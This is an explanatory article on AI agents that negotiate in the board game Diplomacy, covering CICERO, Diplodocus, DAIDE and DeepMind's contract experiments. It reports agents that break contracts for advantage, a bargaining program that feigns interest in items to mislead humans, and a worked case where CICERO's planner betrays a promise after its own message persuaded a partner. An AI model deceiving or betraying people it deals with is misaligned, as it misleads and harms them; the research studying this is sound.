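# Free-form negotiation as an action channel in Diplomacy-playing AI

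## How Diplomacy is played and why talk matters in it

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954, and it went on sale in the United States in 1959. Each player commands the armies and fleets of one great power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The only element of chance is the draw for countries at the start. Unlike in most war games, players spend much of their time talking. They negotiate before every move, usually in private, and then all move at once.

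In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta presented CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary English. They entered it in 40 games of an online league without telling its opponents that one of the players was a machine, and its average score was more than double theirs. Unlike a chess program, which can only move pieces, CICERO could also send a person more or less any sentence, which raises the question of what follows from giving a game-playing agent that ability.

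### The board and the turn

The map has 75 provinces, land and sea, and 34 of them contain a supply centre. A power may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls. Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three, which leaves 12 unowned. Players usually take those in the first few moves, and after that a power can gain a centre only by taking it from another power. A player who reaches 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. Of the online games collected for training in *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), about 40% had an outright winner and the rest ended in draws.

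The game starts in 1901, and each year has a spring and a fall turn. Each turn begins with talk, for which Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) allows 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 before each later one. CICERO's league allowed five minutes. Each player then secretly writes one order per unit. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also convoy an army across water. The players reveal all the orders together, and fixed rules determine the results. After the fall turn, players recount their centres and add or remove units to match that number.

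Players' promises to each other are not binding, even in writing. The rulebook allows them to say "anything they wish" and even uses a lie to illustrate an ordinary rule about blocked movement. In the example, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold. Germany has ordered an army into Prussia and a fleet into the province that the German army would vacate. Because the Russian army stays, neither German unit moves.

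Renegade Game Studios, which publishes the current edition, says in its *Quick Start Rules* (2023) that lying is part of the game. But it warns that no player starts out strong enough to eliminate another, and that someone who lies all the time will run out of allies.

### Support, and what a promise of it is worth

Most negotiation is about support. All units are equally strong and a province can hold only one, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. The attacker needs support from a second unit, which adds its strength to the attack and may belong to another player.

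Suppose Italy has an army in Greece and wants Bulgaria, a supply centre occupied by a Turkish army. Austria has an army in Serbia, which borders both, and another in Albania, which borders Greece. Italy asks Austria for help, much as in an exchange that Bakhtin and colleagues use to illustrate CICERO: "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Austria agrees. Italy orders its army into Bulgaria, and Turkey orders its army to hold. The outcome now depends on Austria's written orders, which need not include the support it promised.

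| Austria's orders | Strengths | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia holds | Italy 1, Turkey 1 in Bulgaria | The attack fails and nothing moves |
| Serbia supports Greece to Bulgaria | Italy 2, Turkey 1 in Bulgaria | Italy takes Bulgaria; the Turkish army retreats or disbands |
| Serbia moves to Greece, Albania supports it | Italy 1, Turkey 1 in Bulgaria; Austria 2, Italy 1 in Greece | The attack fails and Austria takes Greece |

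If Austria does nothing, Italy has wasted a season and shown Turkey what it was after. The outcome in the last row is worse, because Greece is a supply centre too. Italy could have kept Greece by leaving its army there and supporting it with a fleet in the Ionian Sea. The defence would then have had a strength of two, and the Austrian attack would have failed. But a unit ordered to move cannot receive support to hold, so Italy gave up this defence when it trusted Austria and ordered the army out of Greece.

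Austria also gives something up by keeping its promise, since a unit that supports another can't move that turn. Even if Austria does order the support, a Russian army in Rumania can cut it by attacking Serbia, and Italy is still stuck. The Italian player can tell afterwards whether Austria broke its promise or the support was cut, because the orders are public by then. If Austria broke its promise, the orders don't show whether it had meant to cheat all along or changed its mind later.

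### With talk and without it

Players call communication "press". In full-press Diplomacy they talk privately and freely, in public press everyone sees every message, and in no-press they send no messages. Even then, a player can suggest a move or an alliance by ordering support that nobody asked for.

Paquette and colleagues compared how often powers supported each other's units in a collection of human games with and without talk. The share of support orders that went to a foreign power was nearly the same, at 14.7% in no-press games and 14.4% in games with private messages. But foreign support was more often effective in games with talk, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it. Only 7.7% of foreign supports were effective in no-press games, against 12.1% with public messages and 23.6% with private ones.

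Players who can talk don't offer each other more support, but their support is about three times as likely to matter. Some of that gap may come from signalling, since players in no-press games, who can't talk, sometimes order a support only to send a message. Players also chose which variant to play, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, a support order must exactly match the move it supports, which is hard when players can't tell each other their orders.

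### Allies who are also rivals

Only one player can win outright, and until someone does, nobody gets far alone. The scoring in CICERO's games, which ended after the year 1908 if no one had won by then, keeps both pressures on. An outright winner takes 100%. Otherwise each player's score is the square of their centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

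Suppose a game stops with four survivors on 12, 10, 7 and 5 centres. The squares are 144, 100, 49 and 25, which add up to 318, so the scores are 45.3%, 31.4%, 15.4% and 7.9%. The traditional rule for a draw would give each survivor 25%. If the leader had taken one more centre from the player in second place, the leader's score would rise to 52.2% and the second player's would fall to 25.0%. The other two would fall to 15.1% and 7.7% without losing any centres, so they have a reason to help the second player against the leader. Seven players who finished level would each score one seventh, or 14.3%, which is the baseline for any player's average.

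Scores always add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum, and whatever one player gains, the others together lose. Two players in such a game would have nothing to talk about, because each would do better to ignore anything the other wanted them to believe. But Diplomacy has seven players, so Italy and Austria can both gain from Turkey's losses, which gives them real reasons to listen to each other even though they remain rivals.

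### Agents, policies and expected value

In machine learning, an *agent* is a program that takes in a situation and chooses an action. Its *action space* is everything it can output. In no-press Diplomacy, an action is a full set of orders, one per unit. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with three units has about 17,600 possible combinations, and late in the game the number often passes 10²⁰. In full-press Diplomacy, the action space also includes messages.

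An agent's *policy* assigns a probability to every possible action in each situation. Good Diplomacy policies usually involve some randomness, because players move simultaneously and a predictable player is easy to exploit. The *expected value* of an action is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

For the Bulgarian attack, suppose we count only centres and allow Austria two choices. With probability *p* Austria supports the attack and Italy gains a centre; otherwise Austria takes Greece and Italy loses one. The expected value of attacking is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, while staying home with the fleet in support is worth zero. Italy should therefore attack only if it thinks Austria is more likely than not to keep its word. A message from Austria can change only Italy's estimate of *p*, but that can be enough to decide where the Italian army goes.

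### Why self-play is not enough

Many of the best-known game-playing programs learned by *self-play*, in which an agent repeatedly plays copies of itself and adjusts its policy according to the results. In two-player zero-sum games, suitable self-play algorithms provably converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In a balanced game, a player who follows such a policy will not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that self-play can cycle through policies without converging when players have hidden information, as in poker, so the choice of algorithm matters.

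Diplomacy offers no such guarantee, as an attack on Bulgaria shows. Italy can attack from Greece while Austria supports from Serbia, or they can swap roles. Either plan works, but if both attack, they block each other, and if both support, neither moves. A group of players who always do it one way has no reason to change, and a newcomer with the opposite habit will keep failing among them, however well it plays otherwise.

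Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, tested this with DORA, an agent that learned entirely by self-play, without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games (78% after a correction for luck). In the seven-player game, one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an older agent built on human games, scored 11.0%, below an equal share. A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%, which suggests that DORA was not simply weak at the larger game. When one DORA played six copies of a DORA from a separate training run, it scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run was outnumbered. Each run seems to have developed its own conventions.

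The same group later tested DORA against people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes 200 no-press games, each with one agent and six humans. DORA averaged 13%, while two versions of a new agent, Diplodocus, averaged 26% and 27%. Diplodocus had also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for straying too far from the moves humans tend to make. With 50 games per agent, the margins of error are three or four percentage points, too wide to rank the good agents against each other, but DORA was still well behind. Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and each said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus.

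Training an agent on human games and then switching to plain self-play does not guarantee that it will support other powers effectively. When Paquette and colleagues did this, their agent supported other powers more often, but the share of those supports that made any difference fell from 10.2% to 5.3%.

All of that happened without language, which is a far larger set of conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues remark that an agent that invented its own language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. It might coordinate perfectly with copies of itself, but in a code that no human can read.

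The way around this problem is to start from a *language model*, a program that has learned to write by predicting how text continues in large amounts of human writing. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained such models by self-play on a negotiation game whose payoffs could be set anywhere from fully cooperative to strictly competitive. Training raised scores 14- to 17-fold in play between copies and 2.5- to 6-fold in play with humans. No theorem guaranteed the gain with humans, but the models already knew English, so they did not have to invent a language during self-play. CICERO's designers likewise began with a model trained on internet text, then trained it further on the messages from some 40,000 human games of Diplomacy.

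## Orders, structured proposals and free English as kinds of action

When Austria orders its army in Serbia to support the Italian attack on Bulgaria, the rules determine a single result from the units' positions and the other players' orders. If Austria just tells Italy that the support is coming, the message affects the board only if the Italian player believes it, or at least takes it into account, and acts differently.

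### What makes a channel open

An *open channel* is a kind of action whose effects the rules of the game do not fully determine, because those effects depend on what a person believes and does. The test is what an action would still change if everyone else did exactly what they would have done without it. An order could still move a unit, block one or add strength to an attack, but a message would change nothing.

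Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, a study from DeepMind, write the rules as a function *T*. It takes the current state of the board, *s*, and everyone's orders, and returns the next state:

$$s' = T(s, a_1, \ldots, a_7)$$

Messages are not among the inputs. If Austria sends Italy a message *m*, it can reach the board only by changing the policy from which Italy's orders come:

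$$a_{\text{Italy}} \sim \pi_{\text{Italy}}(\cdot \mid s, m)$$

Even this is incomplete, because *T* doesn't represent other things the Italian player may do, such as show the message to Turkey, hold it against Austria in their next game, complain to the organisers or stop playing.

Nobody can react to a secret order until the game resolves it. Everyone can then draw conclusions from it, and a player can exploit those conclusions, as one of the borderline cases below shows.

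The number of possible outputs has little to do with whether a channel is open. Kramár and colleagues put the number of legal actions on a single turn of Diplomacy at between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴, against fewer than 100 in chess, but each of those actions only gives orders to units on the board. A channel could instead have just two outputs, "yes" and "no", with which Austria can answer Italy's request for support. If Italy puts the chance of support at 40% before the answer and at 70% after a "yes", then by the earlier formula, 2*p* − 1, a "yes" raises the expected value of attacking from −0.2 to 0.4 centres, and the Italian army leaves Greece to attack.

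### Agents that only give orders

Diplodocus, the no-press agent that did well against people, has no way of sending a message. On each turn it draws up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from a neural network and looks one turn ahead, with a second network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. It then adjusts the players' policies against one another over many rounds. Each player *i* in this calculation tries to maximise

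$$\tilde{u}_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

The first term is the player's expected value from following policy $\pi_i$ while the others follow theirs. In the second term, $\tau_i$ is the *anchor policy*, a prediction of what a human would do, learned from human games. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the player's policy departs from that prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing.

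Bakhtin and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1 to predict every player's actions, and the lowest value to choose the program's own orders (the first turn had higher settings). Diplodocus therefore predicts that the other players will act roughly like people, while it plays mostly for its own score. It needs a model of people to play well, even though it can affect them only through its moves on the board.

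### A fixed language for proposals

In January 2002 a group of programmers set out to build an environment in which Diplomacy programs could compete, according to the *DAIDE* page of the site Diplomacy AI - Albert. The programs needed a way to negotiate, and DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* (2010) defines one, built from three-letter words. Italy's request for help in Bulgaria looks like this:

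`PRP (XDO ((AUS AMY SER) SUP (ITA AMY GRE) MTO BUL))`

It proposes (PRP) an order (XDO) in which the Austrian army in Serbia supports the Italian army in Greece in a move to Bulgaria. Austria can accept, refuse, reply that it is none of Italy's business, or report that it does not understand. The language comes in levels, each of which includes all the ones below it. These are some of them:

| Level | What it adds |
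|---|---|
| 0 | Orders only |
| 10 | Peace, alliances and draws |
| 20 | Proposals for particular orders, and for zones that both sides keep empty |
| 30 | Package deals, such as "I support you and you support me" |
| 60 | Insisting, asking questions, saying what one thinks is true |
| 80 | Asking a power to explain why it went back on its word, and apologising |
| 110 | Owing a favour |
| 120 | Forwarding other players' messages |
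| 130 | Asking for reasons |
| 8000 | Any text at all |

The server rejects messages with faulty grammar, but a well-formed message can be false. DAIDE does not guarantee that forwarded messages are genuine, so a player can forward one that nobody sent. Some terms are also vaguely defined. Two programs could agree to "peace", for instance, and still differ over what it forbids. *Coding Press* (2013), in the programming notes for the DAIDE player Albert, treats peace as the basic start of a relationship. Albert proposes it to one power at a time but will consider offers that involve several.

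### Contracts between programs

Kramár and colleagues gave such agreements exact terms. They started with no-press agents trained first to imitate people and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to its results. They then tried two protocols for two agents to agree on a *contract*, which lists the orders each may still give on the coming turn.

Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract available is peace. An agent at peace with another may not attack a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or help any unit do so. Each agent decides separately whether to offer peace to each of the others, and two agents are at peace only if both made the offer. An agent simulates the next turn many times with and without the agreement, and offers peace if its estimated chance of winning is higher with the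 agreement.

Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies every order that both sides will give. Each agent first offers at most one contract to each of the other six. It then chooses one contract from those it has offered or received, and a deal is made only if both sides choose the same one. An agent that asks for too much is likely to lose its partner to a better offer.

The agents therefore look for contracts that suit both sides. They use the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that picks the deal with the largest product of gains:

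$$(d_1 - d_1^0)(d_2 - d_2^0)$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two sides' chances of winning with the deal, and $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ are their chances without it. Suppose Italy and Austria each have a 10% chance without a deal. A contract that raises Italy to 18% and Austria to 11% scores 8 × 1 = 8. One that raises both to 14% scores 4 × 4 = 16, so it ranks higher under the rule, even though the first contract adds more in total. The agents also allow for the possibility of either side making a deal with someone else.

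At first no agent could break a contract. Under Propose-Choose, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not, over 10,000 games for each mix of players. Under Mutual Proposal, they won up to 56% more often. In both cases the advantage grew as more players could negotiate.

Once both sides agree to a binding contract, the rules prevent either from giving a forbidden order, so neither needs to trust the other. Promises in ordinary Diplomacy are not binding, so the group next allowed agents to break their contracts. A Simple Deviator chooses its orders as if it had agreed to nothing. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract and looks for the best orders in response, much as Austria took Greece after promising to help in Bulgaria.

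Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts. They decided whether to break a deal only after making it, when they looked for better orders.

The researchers then tried two defences. A Binary Negotiator stops negotiating for the rest of the game with any agent that has broken a contract with it. A Sanctioning Agent tries to make the offender lose by choosing the orders that maximise its own chance of winning minus the offender's. It will therefore accept a drop of one percentage point in its own chance if the offender's drops by two.

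Refusing to negotiate greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some line-ups removed it. Sanctions were more effective. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

The group also built a Learned Deviator, which adapts to this by keeping its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents. The best version won only 1.7% more often than its opponents under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose, and it kept at least 99.7% of its contracts.

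That figure does not mean the Learned Deviator was honest. In the Mutual Proposal games where it broke a contract, it did so on turn 82 on average, and the games lasted an average of 101 turns. It won 53% of those games, but the betrayal doesn't explain all of that success, because the agent also chose moments when it was already well placed. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players also sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

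Punishing others also hurts the agent that does it, which gives agents a reason to stop. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest that cooperation may need further help, such as repeated games against the same opponents or a reputation system.

All of these defences depend on noticing a breach. A breach of contract is easy to notice, because the published orders are either on the permitted list or not. If Austria had instead written "I've got your back in the Balkans", an agent would first have to work out what Austria had promised.

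### Learning to bargain in English

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs to bargain in ordinary English in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), five years before CICERO. Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and must agree on how to divide them. Each player has private point values for the items, and the full set is worth 10 points to each. After chatting, both enter the split they think they have agreed on, and if the entries differ, neither scores anything.

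The group collected 5,808 such conversations between people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and trained a program to imitate them. The program wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

They tried two remedies. In the first, the program practised by talking to another program and learned from its scores. When both programs learned this way, their language drifted away from human English. The researchers therefore let only one program learn from its scores, and regularly retrained it on the human conversations, while its partner continued to imitate people.

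The second remedy was planning. Before each message, the program wrote 10 candidates, simulated five ways in which the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the best average score. These were the results against people, who had been told that their partners were human too:

| Version of the program | Its average score | Human's average score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
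| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With practice | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Only the version with both remedies outscored its human partners. It scored no higher than the plain imitator, but its partners scored lower than the imitator's did. It bargained harder, scoring 8.0 points to the human's 7.1 when they reached a deal, but more than four in ten conversations ended without one.

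The same version had scored 8.3 and reached a deal 94.4% of the time against the imitating program. Lewis and colleagues explain that it tended to repeat the same demand in new words. This worked on the simulated partner, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The program had planned its messages for a partner more patient than real people, and knowing the scoring rules could not have corrected that mistake.

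The program also asked for things it did not want. In one conversation, the two hats were worth five points each to it, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. It began by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. When the human refused, it appeared to concede, replying that it needed the hats and the human could have the rest. The human agreed and scored six points, while the program scored all ten.

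Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" of this, without giving a number, and concluded that their agents had learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. A simpler possible explanation is that asking for nearly everything is a common opening bid, and the program picked messages that led to high scores in its simulations. The experiment did not test whether the program represented what the human believed. Either way, the opening request could give the human a false idea of what the program valued.

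CICERO had the same freedom to write anything, though its designers tied its messages to the orders it was planning.

### A bluff, a friendly move and a menu of phrases

A poker player with a weak hand bets heavily, hoping the opponent will fold a better one. Under the rules, the chips go into the pot, but whether the opponent folds depends on what they believe about the cards, so betting is an open channel by the definition above.

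A poker bet is a very narrow form of communication, though. It can suggest only how strong one hand is, the opponent can only fold, call or raise, and the rules set the cost of each. A program playing one opponent can mix bluffs and strong bets in the proportions of a Nash equilibrium and rely on the same guarantee as in any other two-player zero-sum game, so it doesn't need to know how people interpret its bets.

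In no-press Diplomacy, a player can support a neighbour as a sign of friendship. The rules determine the order's effect on the board, so the order itself belongs to a closed channel, but as a signal it belongs to an open one because the neighbour has to notice it and work out what it means.

The experts who reviewed the Diplodocus tournament often disagreed about such moves. One praised a version of Diplodocus for signalling "alliances in very human ways", through its supports and the units it chose to build. Another thought many of that version's signals were meaningless. Another program, BRBot, made friendly moves towards every power at once, which one expert considered the same as signalling nothing.

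Some orders serve only as messages. According to a guide to no-press play on diplom.org, the program that runs an email game often accepts orders that the official rules do not allow and publishes them with the results, where other players can read them. An impossible order cannot affect the board, so the only reason to send one is for other players to see it.

Whether a menu of fixed phrases is an open or closed channel depends on who reads the messages. In the experiments of Kramár and colleagues, every player was a program, and a proposal could lead only to a contract or a set of orders. The channel was closed because no person's beliefs were involved. But the DAIDE server also hosts games between people and programs. There, a "yes" from a program playing Austria can lead a person playing Italy to move an army out of Greece, just as it would in English. The person can also respond in ways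 that have nothing to do with orders, so the channel is open even though the program can't write its own sentences.

A DAIDE program below Level 8000 has words only for the game, so it can ask a player for support in Bulgaria but not for their real name. At Level 8000 it can use free text and ask for either. A program writing free text may still rely mostly on stock phrases. When the imitating program in *Deal or No Deal?* talked to another program, 76% of its messages already appeared in its training data.

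## How CICERO turned its plans into messages

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate their program, CICERO, with an exchange in which it plays Austria. CICERO asks Italy to support its army from Vienna into Bohemia, and Italy asks for help with Bulgaria in return. CICERO replies, "Sure thing! I have ordered SER to support GRE to BUL."

Meta's announcement of the program, *CICERO* (2022), lists four steps behind a reply like this. CICERO first predicts what every player will do, using the board and the conversations so far. A planner refines those predictions and picks orders for CICERO and for Italy. A language model then writes several messages to fit the orders, and filters reject the bad ones.

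### The model that writes

CICERO's language model has 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. That was small even in 2022. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. CICERO's model was first trained on internet text, where it learned to restore passages that the researchers had damaged. It was then trained on Diplomacy games from webDiplomacy, a site where people play online. The full collection held 125,261 games, of which 40,408 contained dialogue, with 12.9 million messages in total.

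According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), the model learned to predict a message from the board, the recent orders, the sender's conversations with all six other players, some details of the game, and the sender's rating on a scale from one to five. During play the researchers always set the rating to five, roughly the top fifth of players, so that CICERO would write like the better players.

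CICERO's opening messages were weak because at the start of a game there is no conversation to continue. The team therefore added two messages by Diplomacy experts to the message history, as if CICERO had just sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of openings, people preferred the ones CICERO wrote with these added messages 73% of the time.

A model with only this training might well answer Italy with "Sure thing!", since people often do. But nothing would connect the answer to the orders Austria was about to give.

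### Labelling messages with plans

An *intent* connects CICERO's plans to its messages. It is a set of planned orders for the sender and the recipient, which the model receives along with its other inputs. Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the orders the two players would most likely give, on this turn and the next few, if neither sent another message.

During play, the planner supplies the intent. For training, the researchers had to work out an intent for each of the millions of human messages, because players don't record their plans with their messages. The orders that the two players later gave would not have been a reliable source, because the sender may have been lying or a later message may have changed the plan.

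CICERO's developers trained a second model to predict orders from conversations and used its predictions to label the messages. To label a message from Austria to Italy, they cut the conversation off just after it and added two invented lines, in which each player tells the other "I've entered those orders." The model then predicted orders as if the two had just agreed on whatever the message proposed. When it predicted Italy's orders, the developers also hid Italy's conversations with everyone else, so that Italy would appear to be coordinating only with Austria.

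To check the labels, the researchers went through 194 messages by hand and noted the orders each one mentioned. They then counted how often the predicted orders included them:

| Version of the labelling model | Predictions that included the noted orders |
|---|---|
| Plain model | 77% |
| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue | 87% |
| With the invented agreement added | 93% |
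| With likely lies removed from its training data | 97% |

The last improvement comes to about eight messages. The 97% measures only how well the labels fit the words, not how honest the messages are.

To find likely lies, the team relied on the fact that people complain about them. They put together a set of complaints, *M*, with phrases like "you lied to me last turn". An earlier dialogue model, which did not use intents, then estimated how likely each player was to send one of them at the start of the next turn. The "lie score" of a turn is

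$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

Here $D_t$ is the conversation on turn *t*, $s_{t+1}$ is the situation after the orders, and $P_{i \to j}(m)$ is the probability that player *i* sends complaint *m* to player *j*. Because the formula takes the maximum over all pairs, a single likely complaint gives the whole turn a high score.

The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. They chose that cut-off, so 5% is not an estimate of how often people lie in Diplomacy. The score also can't distinguish a planned lie from a change of mind, since both anger the other player, and it misses lies the victim never notices.

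This filter applied only to the labelling model's training data. The team trained the dialogue model on all 12.9 million messages, including the lies, except for 20,563 set aside for validation.

The labels determine what the dialogue model learned from lies in human games. Suppose a human Austria promised to support Italy into Bulgaria but took Greece instead. The labelling model had learned mostly from players who did what they said, so it would probably label the promise with the support order. The lie would then train the dialogue model to write such a promise when the plan is to give support, as an honest message would. If the labelling model instead predicted the betrayal, the dialogue model would learn to promise support when the plan is to attack.

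Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked on CICERO, gave a more flattering account in Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. He said the language model had to overcome the "density of human lying in the training data", and that CICERO learned, as the best human players do, that lying is a poor strategy. The published design suggests that CICERO's honesty came instead from the training labels, which the researchers arranged so that messages would match plans. The dialogue model never played a game from which it could learn whether honesty was the better strategy.

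The intents changed what CICERO wrote. In one position where it played England and planned to convoy an army to Belgium, it asked France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" When the researchers gave it a plan to help France take Belgium instead, it offered France support.

Two expert players, both members of the team, rated messages for 126 positions without knowing which model had written them. Messages from a model given only the conversation matched the planned orders 76% of the time. This rose to 83% when the model was also given the state of the game, and to 93% when intents were added. The share of messages the experts rated notably better than an average human's rose from 21% to 29% and then 37%. Even with intents, nine of the 126 messages did not fit the plan, which is one reason CICERO needed filters.

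### Predicting the other players

Like Diplodocus, CICERO starts from an anchor policy, but its anchor also depends on the conversation. A model trained on human games predicts every player's orders from the board and the messages.

On its own, this model's predictions are very easy to manipulate. In an example from Brown and colleagues, it assigned a 94% probability to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia, which wanted that army in Belgium instead, then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the predicted probability of a convoy to Belgium rose to 85%. In human games, people rarely send such thanks without an actual agreement, so the model had learned to associate the thanks with the move.

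The planner corrects for this by also considering what each set of orders is worth to the player who gives it. It uses an algorithm called piKL, which updates the players' policies over many rounds. In round *t*, it computes for each player *i*

$$\pi_i^{\Delta t}(a_i) \propto \tau_i(a_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i^{t-1}(a_i)}{\lambda}\right)$$

In this formula, $\tau_i(a_i)$ is the anchor policy's probability for the orders $a_i$, and $Q_i^{t-1}(a_i)$ is the score the player can expect from them if the others follow their policies from the previous round. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. The algorithm then averages the new policy with those of all the earlier rounds:

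$$\pi^t = \frac{t-1}{t}\,\pi^{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\,\pi^{\Delta t}$$

Suppose Italy has promised to support Austria into Bohemia. Given that conversation, the anchor policy makes the support nine times as likely as an Italian move into Vienna, which the Austrian army is about to leave. But the move would be worth 0.02 more to Italy, on a scale where 1 is the whole score. The formula gives an 89% probability that Italy chooses the support over the move if λ is 0.3, and a probability of practically zero if λ is 0.001.

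Because the kind of player CICERO is facing is unknown, it uses six values of λ between those two, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and equally weighted. In this example, the average is about 53% if the expected scores stay fixed. CICERO also adjusts all six values according to how uncertain the position is, because the team noticed that people seemed less sensitive to small gains when the outcome was still very uncertain.

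CICERO relies more on a promise if keeping it would benefit the player who made it, and it treats Russia's thanks the same way. If the convoy to Belgium is bad for England, the convoy's low expected score counts against it, even when the message makes it look likely. CICERO has no separate system for detecting lies in the messages it receives.

Because conversations are private, CICERO makes these predictions for one other player at a time. If Austria and Italy secretly agree to cooperate, a prediction of France's orders should not assume that France knows. For each pair of CICERO and another player, the planner considers up to 35 sets of orders per player and runs 256 rounds, using a simpler model without dialogue for the other five players. It then combines the six predictions, giving extra weight to combinations that suggest other players have coordinated in conversations CICERO could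 not see.

### How much a promise weighs

Once it has these predictions, CICERO chooses its own orders by maximising

$$u(a, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

The first term is the score CICERO expects from orders *a* against the predicted play of everyone else. The second term is higher for orders a human would be more likely to give after the same conversation. It is the only part of the formula that CICERO's own promises directly affect.

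Suppose CICERO, as Austria, has promised Italy support into Bulgaria, and the conversation makes that order nine times as likely under the anchor policy as taking Greece. CICERO will take Greece anyway if the expected gain is more than

$$0.003 \times \ln 9 \approx 0.0066$$

That is about two-thirds of one percentage point of the total score. In the four-way finish described earlier, one extra centre raised the leader's score by 6.9 points, so an additional one-in-ten chance of gaining one would outweigh the promise. A firmer promise would not raise the threshold much, because the logarithm grows slowly. If the conversation made the support 99 times as likely, the threshold would be 1.4 points, and at 999 times it would be 2.1 points.

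Brown and colleagues describe the effect as a preference for consistency with the dialogue when several actions have similar values. Bakhtin and colleagues used a smaller λ for CICERO's own choice than for its predictions of other players, to give it more room to depart from what a human would do. Four of the six λ values for other players are at least three times as high as CICERO's own, before the adjustment for uncertainty. CICERO therefore generally predicts that other players will stick to their conversations more closely than it does. On the first turn, the team multiplied the λ values by ten to get more human-like openings.

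CICERO keeps no list of its promises. The anchor policy only predicts what a person would do after a similar conversation, and it was trained on games in which some people broke their word. A promise can also drop out of the models' input. Answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official in December 2022, the team explained that the models typically receive only the last few turns of dialogue.

A human player would also worry about losing Italy's trust. CICERO estimates the score with a network trained by self-play without messages. The network's input includes recent orders, and the self-play stayed close to human habits, so the estimate may account for some retaliation after an attack. But the network can't distinguish an attack that broke a promise from one that didn't.

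Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO modelled dialogue only in terms of the current turn's orders, not how its messages would affect relationships later in the game. This limitation is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that CICERO can work out whose support it will need later and plan how to win that player's favour.

### Why the plan keeps changing

CICERO replans after every message it sends or receives, because each one may change what the players are likely to do. When the turn ends, it plays its most recent plan.

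In one test position, CICERO was playing France and had just asked England to stop fighting. The team tried three replies from England. When England agreed to withdraw its fleet if France did the same, CICERO estimated an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and planned to pull back its own fleet and start moving its armies away from the coast. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, CICERO expected an attack and planned to attack Edinburgh. In the third reply, England also wanted France to move two armies out of Kiel and Holland. CICERO still planned to withdraw the fleet, but it left the armies on the coast because moving them would have made it too vulnerable.

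This flexibility can lead CICERO to break its promises. Suppose CICERO is playing Austria, and attacking Greece would gain it 3 points if Italy's army leaves but lose it 1 point if the army stays, while supporting Italy would gain it 1 point either way. CICERO first estimates a 30% chance that Italy will leave, so attacking Greece is worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1, or 0.2 points. It therefore plans to support Italy and sends Italy a message saying so.

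Italy thanks Austria, and the chance that the Italian army will leave Greece rises to 80%. The attack is now worth 2.2 points, 1.2 more than the support. The promise counts for only 0.66, so CICERO switches to the attack. Its message was true when sent, but it also persuaded Italy to leave Greece open, which made the attack worthwhile.

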